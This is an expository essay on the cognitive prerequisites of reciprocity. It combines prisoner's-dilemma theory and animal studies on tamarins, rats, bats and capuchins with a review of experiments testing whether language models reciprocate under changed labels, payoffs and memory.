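# The cognitive prerequisites of reciprocity and whether language models have them

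## Reciprocity, repeated games and language-model agents

Reciprocity means making a sacrifice to help others, depending on help received or observed. Biologists, psychologists and economists study it because it can explain why unrelated individuals cooperate. More recently, computer scientists have begun studying it in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Companies now let these models negotiate and buy things for people, often dealing with another model.

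Natural selection favours genes that benefit their carrier relative to others, so it is hard to explain why an animal would help another at a loss to itself. The biologist William Hamilton solved part of this puzzle in 1964 by pointing out that an animal that helps its relatives also helps copies of its own genes. To explain help between unrelated animals, Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that a helper can recover its loss later, when the other returns the favour. He called this reciprocal altruism.

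Stevens and Duque (2016), in *The psychology of reciprocal altruism*, illustrate reciprocity with an experiment on pied flycatchers, small birds that nest near one another. An owl appeared at one pair's nest, and one neighbouring pair helped attack it while another did not. An hour later, owls appeared at both neighbours' nests. Of the 32 pairs tested, 30 flew to defend the neighbours who had helped them, none went to the neighbours who had not, and two stayed at home.

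Stevens and Hauser's *Why be nice?* (2004) summarises the conditions Trivers attached to his proposal: the recipient gains a lot while the donor loses little, there are repeated opportunities to cooperate, and cheaters can be detected. If the giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, one favour in each direction leaves both 2 better off, but if the giver loses 3 and the receiver gains 1, both end up worse off. Repeated meetings matter because a favour to someone who never comes back is never returned, and the two must also switch roles often enough for each to receive help. If cheaters go undetected, an individual who takes help and never gives any does better than everyone else, and helping dies out. Stevens and Hauser thought these conditions were much harder for an animal to meet than they look, but other researchers disagree.

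Reciprocity can be direct, indirect or generalised. In direct reciprocity, people help those who helped them, as when someone waters the plants of a neighbour who lent her a ladder. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who helped others, as when someone gives a colleague a lift after seeing him move a friend's furniture. In generalised reciprocity, a person who has received help from anyone goes on to help anyone. For example, after a stranger lets a driver into a queue of traffic, the driver lets the next car in. Stevens and Duque point out that direct and indirect reciprocity require the helper to identify the partner, while generalised reciprocity does not.

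### The prisoner's dilemma

Researchers usually study direct reciprocity with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player's points depend on both choices. These are the usual values, with player A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

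The four payoffs are usually labelled T = 5 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the payoff to the "sucker" who cooperates alone). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. A earns more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so two self-interested players get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

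Cooperation here is help that leaves the helper worse off, in Trivers's sense. If B cooperates, A gives up 2 points by cooperating too, and B gains 3. If B defects, A gives up 1 point by cooperating, and B gains 4. A cannot recover those points in a single round, but repetition makes this possible because B can make its next move depend on A's last one.

In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and Hamilton showed how cooperation could be stable in a repeated game. They used tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. This strategy had already won Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which strategies played against one another. Two other strategies recur in the literature. In permanent retaliation, or grim trigger, a player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. In win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov),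 a player repeats the last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

The strategies respond differently to a single mistake. Suppose two players who use the same strategy have been cooperating, and A defects by accident in round 3. If they play tit-for-tat, B defects in round 4 while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap moves in round 5 and keep alternating, averaging 2.5 points each per round instead of 3. Under permanent retaliation, they never return to mutual cooperation. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift recover quickly. A has just earned 5 and defects again, while B has just earned 0 and switches to defection. Both get 1 point in round 4, so both switch back to cooperation in round 5. However, win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a partner who always defects, because the player cooperates every second round and earns nothing each time.

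### When cooperation can hold

Whether a player benefits from cooperating depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that another follows. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so a player who earns x points in every round can expect x/(1 − δ) in total.

Take a partner who uses permanent retaliation. Steady cooperation brings 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects in the first round gets 5 at once, but from then on the partner defects, and the best reply is to defect as well for 1 point a round. That comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

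R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At exactly 1/2 the two plans tie at 6 points. At 0.8 the cooperator expects 15 and the defector 9.

Tit-for-tat asks for more, because it forgives. A player can defect once, accept the retaliation in the next round by cooperating through it, and then return to mutual cooperation. The defection gains T − R = 2 points now and costs R − S = 3 points in the next round, if there is one. For this not to pay, 3δ must be at least 2:

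δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

A player who alternates between defection and cooperation repeats the same trade, so the same threshold applies. The limit of 1/2 still applies too, since a player can also defect for ever against tit-for-tat, but with these payoffs 2/3 is stricter. At a continuation probability of 0.6, which falls between the two limits, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points. That is more than the 6.5 from defecting for ever against permanent retaliation, but less than the 7.8 or so from alternating against tit-for-tat.

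Win-stay, lose-shift does worse still with these numbers. A player who defects once on such a partner gains 2 points, then loses 2δ in one round of mutual defection before both return to cooperation. Since δ is less than 1 in any game that might end, the gain always exceeds the loss. If R were 4 instead of 3, the gain would shrink to 1 and the loss would grow to 3δ, so a continuation probability of 1/3 would be enough to remove the incentive to defect. This illustrates Stevens and Hauser's point that the stability of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the payoffs.

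In *CoopEval*, a set of cooperation tests for language models, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the result for permanent retaliation. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player gains by changing strategy alone. If every player prefers some other outcome to an equilibrium of the single game, permanent retaliation can sustain that outcome in the repeated game, provided the probability δ is high enough. They add that everyone defecting forever remains an equilibrium, so a δ above the threshold makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but does not guarantee it.

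The derivation also assumes that neither player knows which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round ten, neither has a reason to cooperate in round ten, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to round one. The derivation also values future points as much as present ones, so a player who values future points less needs a higher continuation probability to have a reason to cooperate.

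### How a language model plays

A language model receives and produces text, so the experimenter has to describe the game in words. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2023) used a three-part prompt with the rules, the history of play, and a question asking for the next move. Affonso (2026) adopted this format in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* to test 25 models on 38games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the table above. In round seven, for example, a model would receive the payoffs, the moves from the six earlier rounds, and a request to choose option J or F.

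The letters stand in for "cooperate" and "defect", words that might bias a model's choice. Affonso's software also changed the pair of letters and the order of the options at random. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used the colours blue and yellow for the same reason. Neutral labels don't always hide the game. When Tewolde and colleagues called the options A0 and A1 and left out the game's name, Google's Gemini 3 Flash still wrote that it was looking at a classic prisoner's dilemma. The game is common in textbooks, and presumably in training data, so a model may be recalling what it has read about the game as well as responding to its partner.

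Tewolde and colleagues asked for a percentage for each option instead of a single move, and their software drew the move from those percentages. Once the moves are set, the software works out the points, adds the round to the record and builds the next prompt.

The model retains nothing of the game between prompts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its standard programming interface as stateless in its developer documentation, so the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. The model keeps what it learned in training, so it may be able to explain tit-for-tat, but it has no record of its current partner unless the scaffold, the software around the model, puts one into the prompt.

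Experimenters have given models different amounts of history. Affonso supplied every earlier round, Tewolde and colleagues supplied the last three, and *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the number to measure its effect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, one prompt said that the model was facing the same player each time. In another condition the partners changed, and the prompt said so and left out any history with a particular opponent. In that study, the scaffold determined what the model knew about its partner's identity as well as its partner's past moves.

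Models are also told how likely the game is to continue. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues told them there was an 80 per cent chance of another round. *The Memory Curse* used figures such as 99 per cent, and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) mentioned only a good chance. Yet the CoopEval games always ran for 15 rounds, with later points counting for less to match the stated probability, and Chaipat and colleagues' games always ran for 30. A model that cooperates because the game will probably continue is therefore relying on what it was told, with no experience of games that stop early.

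Models do respond to such statements. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which puts both thresholds at 1/2, well below the stated 80 per cent. Six models averaged 1.10 points when they played a single round, close to the 1 point each player gets for mutual defection. When they played repeatedly, they averaged 1.77, most of the way to the 2 points for mutual cooperation. Affonso told the models which round would be the last, and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time up to round nine and never in round ten.

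Models cooperate at very different rates under the same rules. In Affonso's results, the rates range from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that gap may come from the opponents, because Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models, many of which defected.

### Reasoning and instruction-tuned models

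Developers train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before answering, and instruction-tuned models mainly to follow instructions and answer directly. The categories overlap in practice, since an experimenter can ask an instruction-tuned model to think step by step, and some models run in either mode. Tewolde and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash once with reasoning and once with an instruction to return only the answer.

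Chaipat and colleagues tested whether written reasoning affects the choices of one small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games against five fixed opponents and was shown the payoffs and the last ten rounds. In its reasoning before most moves, it reviewed the history, guessed the opponent's strategy and calculated the expected points. The researchers cut this text off after each sentence and measured which move the model would then choose. They also deleted single sentences and measured the effect on what followed. The choice typically settled only after 98 per cent of the text, and the guess about the opponent tended to come before it. At least in this model, then, the reasoning was more than a justification for a decision already made.

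That does not mean that reasoning makes a model more or less cooperative. Earlier studies found reasoning models less cooperative than others, but in CoopEval's single-round games, recent models of both kinds almost always defected. Affonso also found little difference between versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point.

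The capacities to look for are the ones these strategies require. Tit-for-tat requires remembering the partner's last move and, when there are several partners, recognizing which one is present. Any strategy that withholds help from defectors depends on cheater detection. The thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 matter only to a player patient enough to give up 2 points now for more later. Indirect reciprocity requires using reputation, meaning information about how a partner has treated others.

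## Does reciprocity need much cognition?

Researchers first listed these cognitive capacities to explain why animals so seldom seem to return favours. In 2004 Stevens and Hauser argued that reciprocity requires patience, a sense of number, memory, self-control and the ability to detect cheaters. They expected reciprocity to be rare outside humans, and to matter little to animal societies where it does occur, because most animals are sharply limited in these capacities. They allowed that some exchanges might need only some of the capacities, and much of the later debate has been about how many.

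### The argument from cognitive limits

Reciprocity takes patience because the helper gives something up now and benefits later. Pigeons and rats lose interest in delayed food within seconds, and blue jays kept cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma only when the experiment made them wait for their food whichever move they chose.

A sense of number matters because favours can be unequal. An animal that gives four apples and gets one back can notice the bad trade only if it can compare the amounts. Researchers have trained rats to press a key a set number of times for food. When the target is four, a rat usually presses exactly four times, with an occasional three or five. When the target is 24, it often stops anywhere between 20 and 30. Rhesus monkeys choosing between two amounts of food reliably take the larger if both are below four, but with bigger numbers they do so only when the difference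 is large. Stevens and Hauser concluded that animals have an exact sense of number up to about four and an approximate one beyond that.

The evidence on self-control comes from a task devised by the psychologist Sally Boysen. She offered chimpanzees two quantities of food and gave them the one they had not pointed at, so they had to point at the smaller quantity to get the larger. Stevens and Hauser compared pointing at the smaller quantity to giving food away in the hope of a return. The chimpanzees kept pointing at the larger quantity. But when Boysen hid the food under cards marked 1 and 4, chimpanzees who already knew the numerals soon pointed at the 1, so they could learn the rule when they couldn't see the food. In *Cooperative brains*, a longer version of their argument, Stevens and Hauser report that macaques and squirrel monkeys also pointed at the larger quantity, but learned not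 to once doing so got them no food. Tamarins never learned, even when they got nothing.

There was less evidence on the other two capacities, memory and cheater detection. Memories fade, and every extra partner adds more favours to track, but few studies had measured how this affects cooperation in animals. Hardly anyone had studied how animals detect cheaters.

Most of these tests do not involve one animal helping another, so they show that animals have these limits but not that the limits prevent reciprocity. An animal with an approximate sense of number would not notice if a partner returned 22 items for 24, but it would notice if the partner returned one for four. Stevens and Hauser accepted that imprecise counting is no obstacle where animals tolerate a rough balance.

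### The tamarin experiment

Hauser and his colleagues had published a more direct test in 2003 with cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. A tamarin could pull a tool that delivered food to an unrelated partner and nothing to itself. The experimenters trained one partner to always pull and another to never pull. The other tamarins then pulled far more often for the partner who always gave them food than for the one who never did.

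The team tested whether tamarins are more generous simply because they are well fed. One untrained animal, A, could pull to get one piece of food for itself and three for its partner, B. On the next turn, B could pull to give A two pieces and get nothing itself. A always pulled, so B always ate well, but B did not give food in return. Stevens and Hauser concluded that tamarins distinguish a gift from food they receive as a by-product of another animal's meal.

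The researchers considered the system unstable, even though this looks like evidence for reciprocity. Even with the partner who always gave, tamarins pulled less than half the time, and they pulled less as each game went on. In untrained pairs, one animal often failed to pull twice in a row, and cooperation then ended.

The low rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The trained partner gave food whatever the tamarin did, so a purely self-interested tamarin would never have pulled. The experiment also shows that conditional cooperation can't depend on one of the proposed requirements, the kind of self-control that Boysen's task measures. Tamarins did worst on that task, yet they helped a generous partner more than a selfish one.

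Later findings of misconduct against Hauser raise the question of whether the result is sound. Harvard investigated him and held him responsible for eight instances, according to Harvard Magazine's *Research misconduct by former Harvard professor Marc Hauser reported* (2012). The US Office of Research Integrity listed six findings in the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012). They include fabricated data in a 2002 paper on how tamarins learn sound patterns, false statements in two papers from 2007, and false coding or reporting in unpublished work. None of the six concerns the food-giving experiment or any study of number. Hauser neither admitted nor denied the misconduct.

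Harvard's count is higher than the federal one, so it could cover other work. But in a letter published by WBUR (2010), a Harvard dean wrote that three publications needed correction or retraction. The federal notice also faults three published papers, and the 2003 paper is not one of them.

A more serious problem is that a later experiment with tamarins had a different result. *These little monkeys share altruistic trait with humans, UW study shows*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes tamarins that gave food to their mates even when the mates had been stingy before. This help didn't depend on help received, so it wasn't reciprocity. However, the tamarins were long-standing couples, which may have less reason than other pairs to respond to a single refusal.

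### Four ways to return a favour

Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, reply that only one form of reciprocity needs most of what Stevens and Hauser listed. They distinguish four mechanisms, building on work by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, who separated attitudinal from calculated reciprocity, and by Gabriele Schino and Filippo Aureli, who proposed that individuals can keep track of favours through their emotions.

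In hard-wired reciprocity, receiving help triggers help in return, automatically and at once. Plants and the fungi on their roots exchange nutrients this way. Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, notes that although neither has a brain, both reward partners that supply more and punish those that supply less.

In attitudinal reciprocity, an animal gives its partner a tag such as "was nice" after each encounter, replacing the previous tag. Ordinary conditioning could produce the tag, since the animal learns to associate a partner who brings food with something good. Pigeons have memorised 800 to 1,200 associations and baboons at least 3,500, so many species seem able to tag the members of a group.

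Emotion-based reciprocity works over months or years. Good experiences with a partner build a bond, and the animal helps those it is bonded to. Schino and Aureli call this emotional bookkeeping. Berra (2014) explains in *An evolutionary Ockham's razor to reciprocity* that the feeling replaces a detailed account of benefits. The animal also needs no exchange rate between grooming, food and support in fights, because all three strengthen the same bond.

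In calculated reciprocity, an animal remembers how much help it received from a partner and works out how much to give back.

| Mechanism | What the helper must remember | Must it recognise the partner? | What it does with the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired | Nothing | No | Responds at once | Plants and root fungi |
| Attitudinal | Whether the last encounter was good or bad | Yes for direct and indirect reciprocity, no for generalised | Replaces the old tag with the new one | Norway rats, capuchins |
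| Emotion-based | How it feels about the partner | Yes | Adds up experiences into a bond | Vampire bats, capuchins |
| Calculated | Who gave what, when and how much | Yes | Computes what it owes | Adult humans |

Only calculated reciprocity requires working out amounts and remembering separate events in detail. Tit-for-tat is closer to the attitudinal kind, since it uses only the partner's last move. So a language model that could not keep a tally of favours might still reciprocate.

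The reply deals less completely with patience. An animal that responds to a tag or a bond reacts to the past and doesn't need to foresee a reward. Berra argues that natural selection has already favored responses whose benefits outweigh their costs. But an animal that must learn from experience that helping is rewarded still has to connect the help it gave with a reward that comes much later.

Carter sees the deeper disagreement as one about how animals come to reciprocate. Some researchers expect them to learn it by the same general process by which a pigeon learns to peck a key. Others expect evolution to have produced specialised mechanisms for it, like the memory that lets birds that hide food remember thousands of hiding places for months. In 2005 Stevens, Hauser and a colleague accepted that reciprocity could occur where such a mechanism had evolved. How often that has happened is still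 an open question, which only evidence from particular species can settle.

### Norway rats

Michael Taborsky's group in Bern has produced much of the evidence on rats using one basic set-up. *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats* (Enghelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky, 2023) describes it in detail. In the experience phase, a partner can pull a stick that moves a tray of food to the rat under study, which has no stick. A day or two later, they swap roles for seven minutes, and each pull by the rat under study gives its partner one oat flake and itself nothing. In most versions, the experimenters compare how often a rat pulls for a partner that fed it and for one that did not.

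Rats pull more for partners who fed them, even after delays of up to six days, and *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* reports that they also do this with four partners. Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, found that female rats also pull more for a stranger after others have helped them. Carter reports that in a second study by Rutte and Taborsky, help from anyone raised pulling by 20 per cent, and help from the same partner raised it by a further 51 per cent. Schweinfurth and Call say only that the same partner's advantage was more than 20 per cent. Males reciprocate directly but don't extend help to strangers, and *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (2026) still describes the evidence for this sex difference that way.

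As with the tamarins, receiving food might simply make a rat generous. One experiment tested this by feeding rats in the presence of another rat that had not provided the food. The fed rats did not repay the other rat. Critics also object that the task is artificial and requires training. The 2020 review *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* answers that rats also groom those who groomed them, which takes no training.

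Calculation is unlikely to explain reciprocity in rats, because they don't match what they give to what they received. Their number sense also extends only to about six, fewer than the grooming bouts they return. Bonds are an unlikely explanation too, because rats showed no sign of forming any after sharing a cage for more than a year and a half. That leaves attitudinal reciprocity, which predicts that how a rat treats a partner depends only on their last encounter.

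*Rats play tit-for-tat instead of integrating social experience* (Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2019) tested this prediction. Some partners helped on three consecutive days and failed to help on the fourth, while others did the opposite. The rats based their help mainly on what a partner did on the fourth day, whereas a rat that added up its experience would have favoured the partner that had helped on three days. Schweinfurth pointed out in the University of St Andrews' *I'll scratch yours if you scratch mine* that no earlier study had given animals such conflicting experience of one partner, so it is unclear how many other species behave this way.

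In the 2023 experiment, some partners were strangers and others had refused to help in an experiment 42 to 64 days earlier. All of them now gave food, but the researchers estimated that the rats pulled roughly 40 per cent less for the old partners than for the strangers. If only the last encounter mattered, the old refusals should have made no difference. However, every familiar partner had refused to help before, so the experiment can't distinguish a long memory for refusals from a general preference for strangers. Some of the rats had also had earlier encounters that the experimenters didn't know about.

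The same experiment showed that the tag can carry more than "good" or "bad". Among strangers, rats gave more to partners who had fed them cheese, their favorite, than to partners who had fed them carrots, although the carrot portions held more calories. *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor* (Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky, 2012) found that the difficulty of pulling the tray affected how sharply rats distinguished helpers from non-helpers. *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation* (2010) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which rats played against tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation dropped sharply when its reward fell from four pellets to two, while defecting on a cooperator still earned six. With the smaller reward, alternating between cooperation and defection earned more than steady cooperation.

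Rats evidently respond to costs and benefits without tracking them exactly. But the more information a tag holds, the more it resembles a rough calculation, so the boundary between the two mechanisms is less sharp than the table suggests.

*Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help* (2024) reports that 19 rats chose partners for a joint task based on whether those partners had earlier freed them from a tube, not on kinship. However, the rats had spent more time with the helpful partners, so familiarity may explain part of the preference.

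### Vampire bats

A vampire bat dies after about 60 hours without blood, but a bat that has fed can save a hungry one by regurgitating some of its meal. Gerald Wilkinson watched more than 100 such feedings in the wild and published the results in 1984. He also ran an experiment with eight unrelated captive bats. Over many days, he repeatedly removed one bat before the others fed and returned it hungry. The bats mostly fed those that had fed them before.

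Stevens and Hauser were unconvinced. Most feedings in the wild were from mothers to their young, and many of the others were between relatives. In the few remaining cases, bats might have mistaken strangers for relatives, and Wilkinson had not tested whether they can tell the difference. The experiment was small, and captivity might have made sharing more important than it is in nature. In the next twenty years, only one other study had tried to repeat the findings, and its bats were related about as closely as grandparent and grandchild.

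Carter and Wilkinson have since repeated the experiment in captivity. They kept individual bats without food for a day and recorded who fed them afterwards. Schweinfurth and Call report that the hungry bats got blood mostly from partners they had fed in the past, and that past feeding predicted donations better than relatedness did. When the researchers removed a bat's main partner, bats with more ties to unrelated roost mates received more food. This weakens the idea that helping unrelated bats is a mistake, since those ties help a bat get food when its main partner is gone.

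Bats that share food also groom one another, and their bonds can last more than ten years. The amounts they give and receive do not match, and reciprocity appears only over long periods or between bonded animals. Schweinfurth and Call therefore classify the bats' reciprocity as emotion-based.

That explanation fits, but it is hard to test. A bat may feed its companion because the companion has fed it, which is reciprocity, or because the two have always roosted together and would share food regardless. To distinguish these, an experimenter would have to stop one bat from helping and see whether the bond weakened, but a bond that took years to form is unlikely to change much in a short experiment. Carter warns that we can infer little about the causes of helping from the fact that it is balanced.

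### Capuchin monkeys

Frans de Waal and a colleague tested brown capuchins with a tray that two monkeys had to pull together. When only one of the two cups held food, the monkey with the empty cup gained nothing directly by pulling, but she was more likely to get food from her partner through the partition if she pulled. In another experiment, a female was more likely to let her neighbour take food if the neighbour had let her take some on the previous turn.

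Stevens and Hauser object that the monkeys mostly let others take food. Fewer than 1 per cent of the almost 10,000 transfers involved one monkey actively giving food to another. The neighbour's earlier behaviour explained less than 10 per cent of the variation, and it had no effect in pairs that included a male. The monkeys were also more tolerant when the food was poor, so they may have been giving up very little. Female capuchins in the wild usually live among relatives, so a habit that evolved for helping kin may have carried over to strangers in captivity.

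Later experiments using levers, joysticks and tokens have found reciprocal giving in capuchins. These findings address the objection about passive sharing better than the one about kinship.

Capuchins use different mechanisms depending on how many partners are present. In a 2012 experiment by Gloria Sabbatini and colleagues, capuchins in pairs shared more with a partner who had just shared with them. In groups of three, where they could choose between partners, they favoured the monkey they had the better relationship with. Testing animals only in pairs can therefore make recent favours look more important than they are in a group.

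Even sympathetic reviewers interpret the same experiment differently. Malini Suchak and de Waal let pairs of capuchins take turns choosing whether to reward only themselves or both monkeys. Schweinfurth and Call interpret the results as evidence of short-term attitudes, because unfamiliar partners also reciprocated. Berra points out that a monkey's choice did not depend on its partner's choice in the previous round, and prefers an emotional explanation. If the previous round made no difference, the experiment is weak evidence that monkeys tag a partner with an attitude based on their last encounter.

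### When animals fail the test

Two studies tested specifically for calculated reciprocity in capuchins and found none. But as Schweinfurth and Call note, the monkeys also failed the part of the experiment that checked whether they understood the task. If a monkey does not realise that pulling a lever feeds its neighbour, its failure to pull is not evidence that it won't return favours. The results don't show that capuchins do calculate either, so the question remains open.

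Chimpanzees have also failed several tests, including two by Alicia Melis and colleagues in 2008. Carter suspects that old friendships interfered, since one chimpanzee always pulled for the same partner. Berra adds that tests lasting minutes or hours may miss exchanges that balance out over months. Researchers watched Japanese macaques for a year and never saw relatives support each other immediately after grooming, but over the year the macaques favoured those who had groomed and supported them most.

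These explanations are plausible, but advocates of reciprocity can't use them to dismiss every failure. A long-term balance may also have causes other than reciprocity. The 2018 study *Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay* describes the sceptics' main alternative, that both animals benefit at once and neither is repaying the other. The finding in its title counts against exact calculation but is compatible with reciprocity based on attitudes and bonds.

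There is some evidence of reciprocity in apes. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees chose rewards for themselves and a neighbour. They chose more generously after others had been generous to them. Seven-year-old children did the same, but five-year-olds did not. Capuchins chose generously only when the experimenters delayed the reward. This resembles the earlier finding that chimpanzees did better when numerals hid the food, and it supports Stevens and Hauser's suspicion that seeing a reward can interfere with helping.

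Comparisons across species fit less well with the argument that reciprocity depends heavily on advanced cognition. Berra cites Schino and Aureli's analysis of 48 groups of female primates from 22 species, in which females gave more grooming to those who groomed them more, even after allowing for kinship. Another analysis, of food sharing, found no significant difference in the strength of reciprocity between monkeys, apes and humans, although the argument implies that it should be stronger in humans.

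### What counts as reciprocity

The dispute is partly about how to define reciprocity. Carter argues that narrow definitions excluded most animal cases before anyone looked at the evidence. Some researchers accept only calculated reciprocity, or only quick exchanges within a single pair. Others require proof that helping reduces the helper's reproductive success at the time, which is very hard to obtain. Still others reject any case in which the helper might benefit directly, even though an act can bring both an immediate benefit and a later return.

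The pied flycatchers from the owl experiment show why the last restriction is a problem. When nests were only 20 to 24 metres apart, the birds helped their neighbours attack an owl whether or not the neighbours had helped them, presumably because an owl that close threatened them too. At 69 to 84 metres, they helped only neighbours who had helped before. The birds also took account of why a neighbour had not helped. In one experiment, recorded calls made it seem that the neighbours were at home but unwilling to help, and the birds later helped them in 2 of 20 cases. When the neighbours had been absent, the birds helped them in 20 of 21. Rival explanations remain. One is that birds avoid certain nests because of parasites, but that would not easily explain the effect of the calls.

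A definition of reciprocity that requires calculation would also exclude much human reciprocity. People keep track of favours with strangers and business partners, but much less with friends, who may take offence at exact repayment. Using a broader definition, *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* (2023) counts more than 160 species with evidence of reciprocal exchange, but notes that researchers still dispute whether great apes return favours over short periods.

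If reciprocity is rare, limited cognition may not be the reason. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), reciprocating robots never appeared spontaneously as the population evolved. When the researchers added one per generation on average, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs and the robots helped one another a good deal. The robots were capable of reciprocity, but evolution did not produce the first reciprocators.

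## What it would mean for a language model to have a capacity

The capuchins that failed to return favours may not have understood that the lever fed their neighbour, so their failure is weak evidence about their capacity for reciprocity. Language models can also fail for reasons unrelated to reciprocity. They can even succeed at a test of reciprocity without having the capacity, because their training data probably include many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma and how to play it.

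Linguists and psychologists handle both problems by separating competence from performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard for a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while one who knows the subject but panics performs badly despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers testing language models watch for good performance without competence but tend to overlook competence masked by bad performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this oversight anthropodenial, Frans de Waal's word for dismissing a capacity because it does not look human.

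Four tests guard against both mistakes:

1. The model's behaviour changes when the relevant information changes.
2. The ability survives new labels, payoffs and cover stories.
3. The ability belongs at least partly to the model, and not only to its scaffold.
4. A failure to cooperate does not count as inability until experimenters have ruled out other explanations.

### Responding to the partner

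A single cooperation rate cannot show whether a model cooperates conditionally. A model that cooperates in 80 per cent of rounds may be responding to a partner that cooperates equally often, or it may cooperate at that rate whatever the partner does. Animal researchers separate these possibilities by fixing the partner's behaviour. Hauser's team, for example, trained one tamarin always to pull and another never to pull.

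In experiments with language models, a short program can serve the same purpose as the trained tamarin. Affonso included fixed strategies so that every model would face the same opponent. But the opponent behaves the same way toward every model only if it ignores the model's moves, as one that always defects does. Tit-for-tat copies its partner's previous move, so it cooperates more with a cooperative model than with a selfish one.

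*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* shows why the opponent matters. People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner, but in only 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, cooperated in every round of both conditions, so it did not use what the prompt said about its partner. It also earned 300 points in 100 rounds, which is possible only if its partners always cooperated too, so the experiment does not show whether it would have retaliated against a defector.

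A two-line program that plays tit-for-tat can pass this test perfectly. It reciprocates, since the help it gives depends on the help it receives, and it has a memory of one move. Passing the test does not show whether it has any more general capacity.

### New labels, payoffs and cover stories

The tit-for-tat program stops working if someone renames the options. If someone changes the payoffs so that cooperating is always the better move, it still answers defection with defection and loses points. A general ability should carry over to such cases. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability partly by its surviving small changes in the wording of a task. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that answers sums from a giant table of memorised results. It would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a new sum. A model that had learned a general method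 would be competent, even if no human adds that way.

Animal researchers have a similar rule, Morgan's canon, which Berra applies to reciprocity. Under this rule, they should not explain behaviour by a higher psychological process when a lower one is enough. For a language model, the simpler explanation is often training-data contamination, meaning that the test, or something very like it, was in the training data. Researchers can check for this by renaming the game.

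In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. When asked for a move without reasoning, the three larger models cooperated every time. They still cooperated in at least 89 per cent of rounds after the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs. But when the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 per cent. In six new dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, it ranged from 0 to 39 per cent.

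Much of the cooperation therefore came from the vocabulary, so the larger models failed the test of new labels. But they passed the test of responding to a partner, because they ended up defecting when they played the smallest model, which almost always defected. The researchers renamed this game only for models playing their own copies, so we don't know whether the larger models would still respond this way to a defector under new labels.

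*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) also changed the incentives. In one version of the repeated game, cooperating gave a higher payoff than defecting in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds and then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. It had probably learned the pattern that players defect at the end of a prisoner's dilemma, and it followed that pattern where there was nothing to gain. Three of ten models defected in the final round without an incentive to do so. The study covers twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

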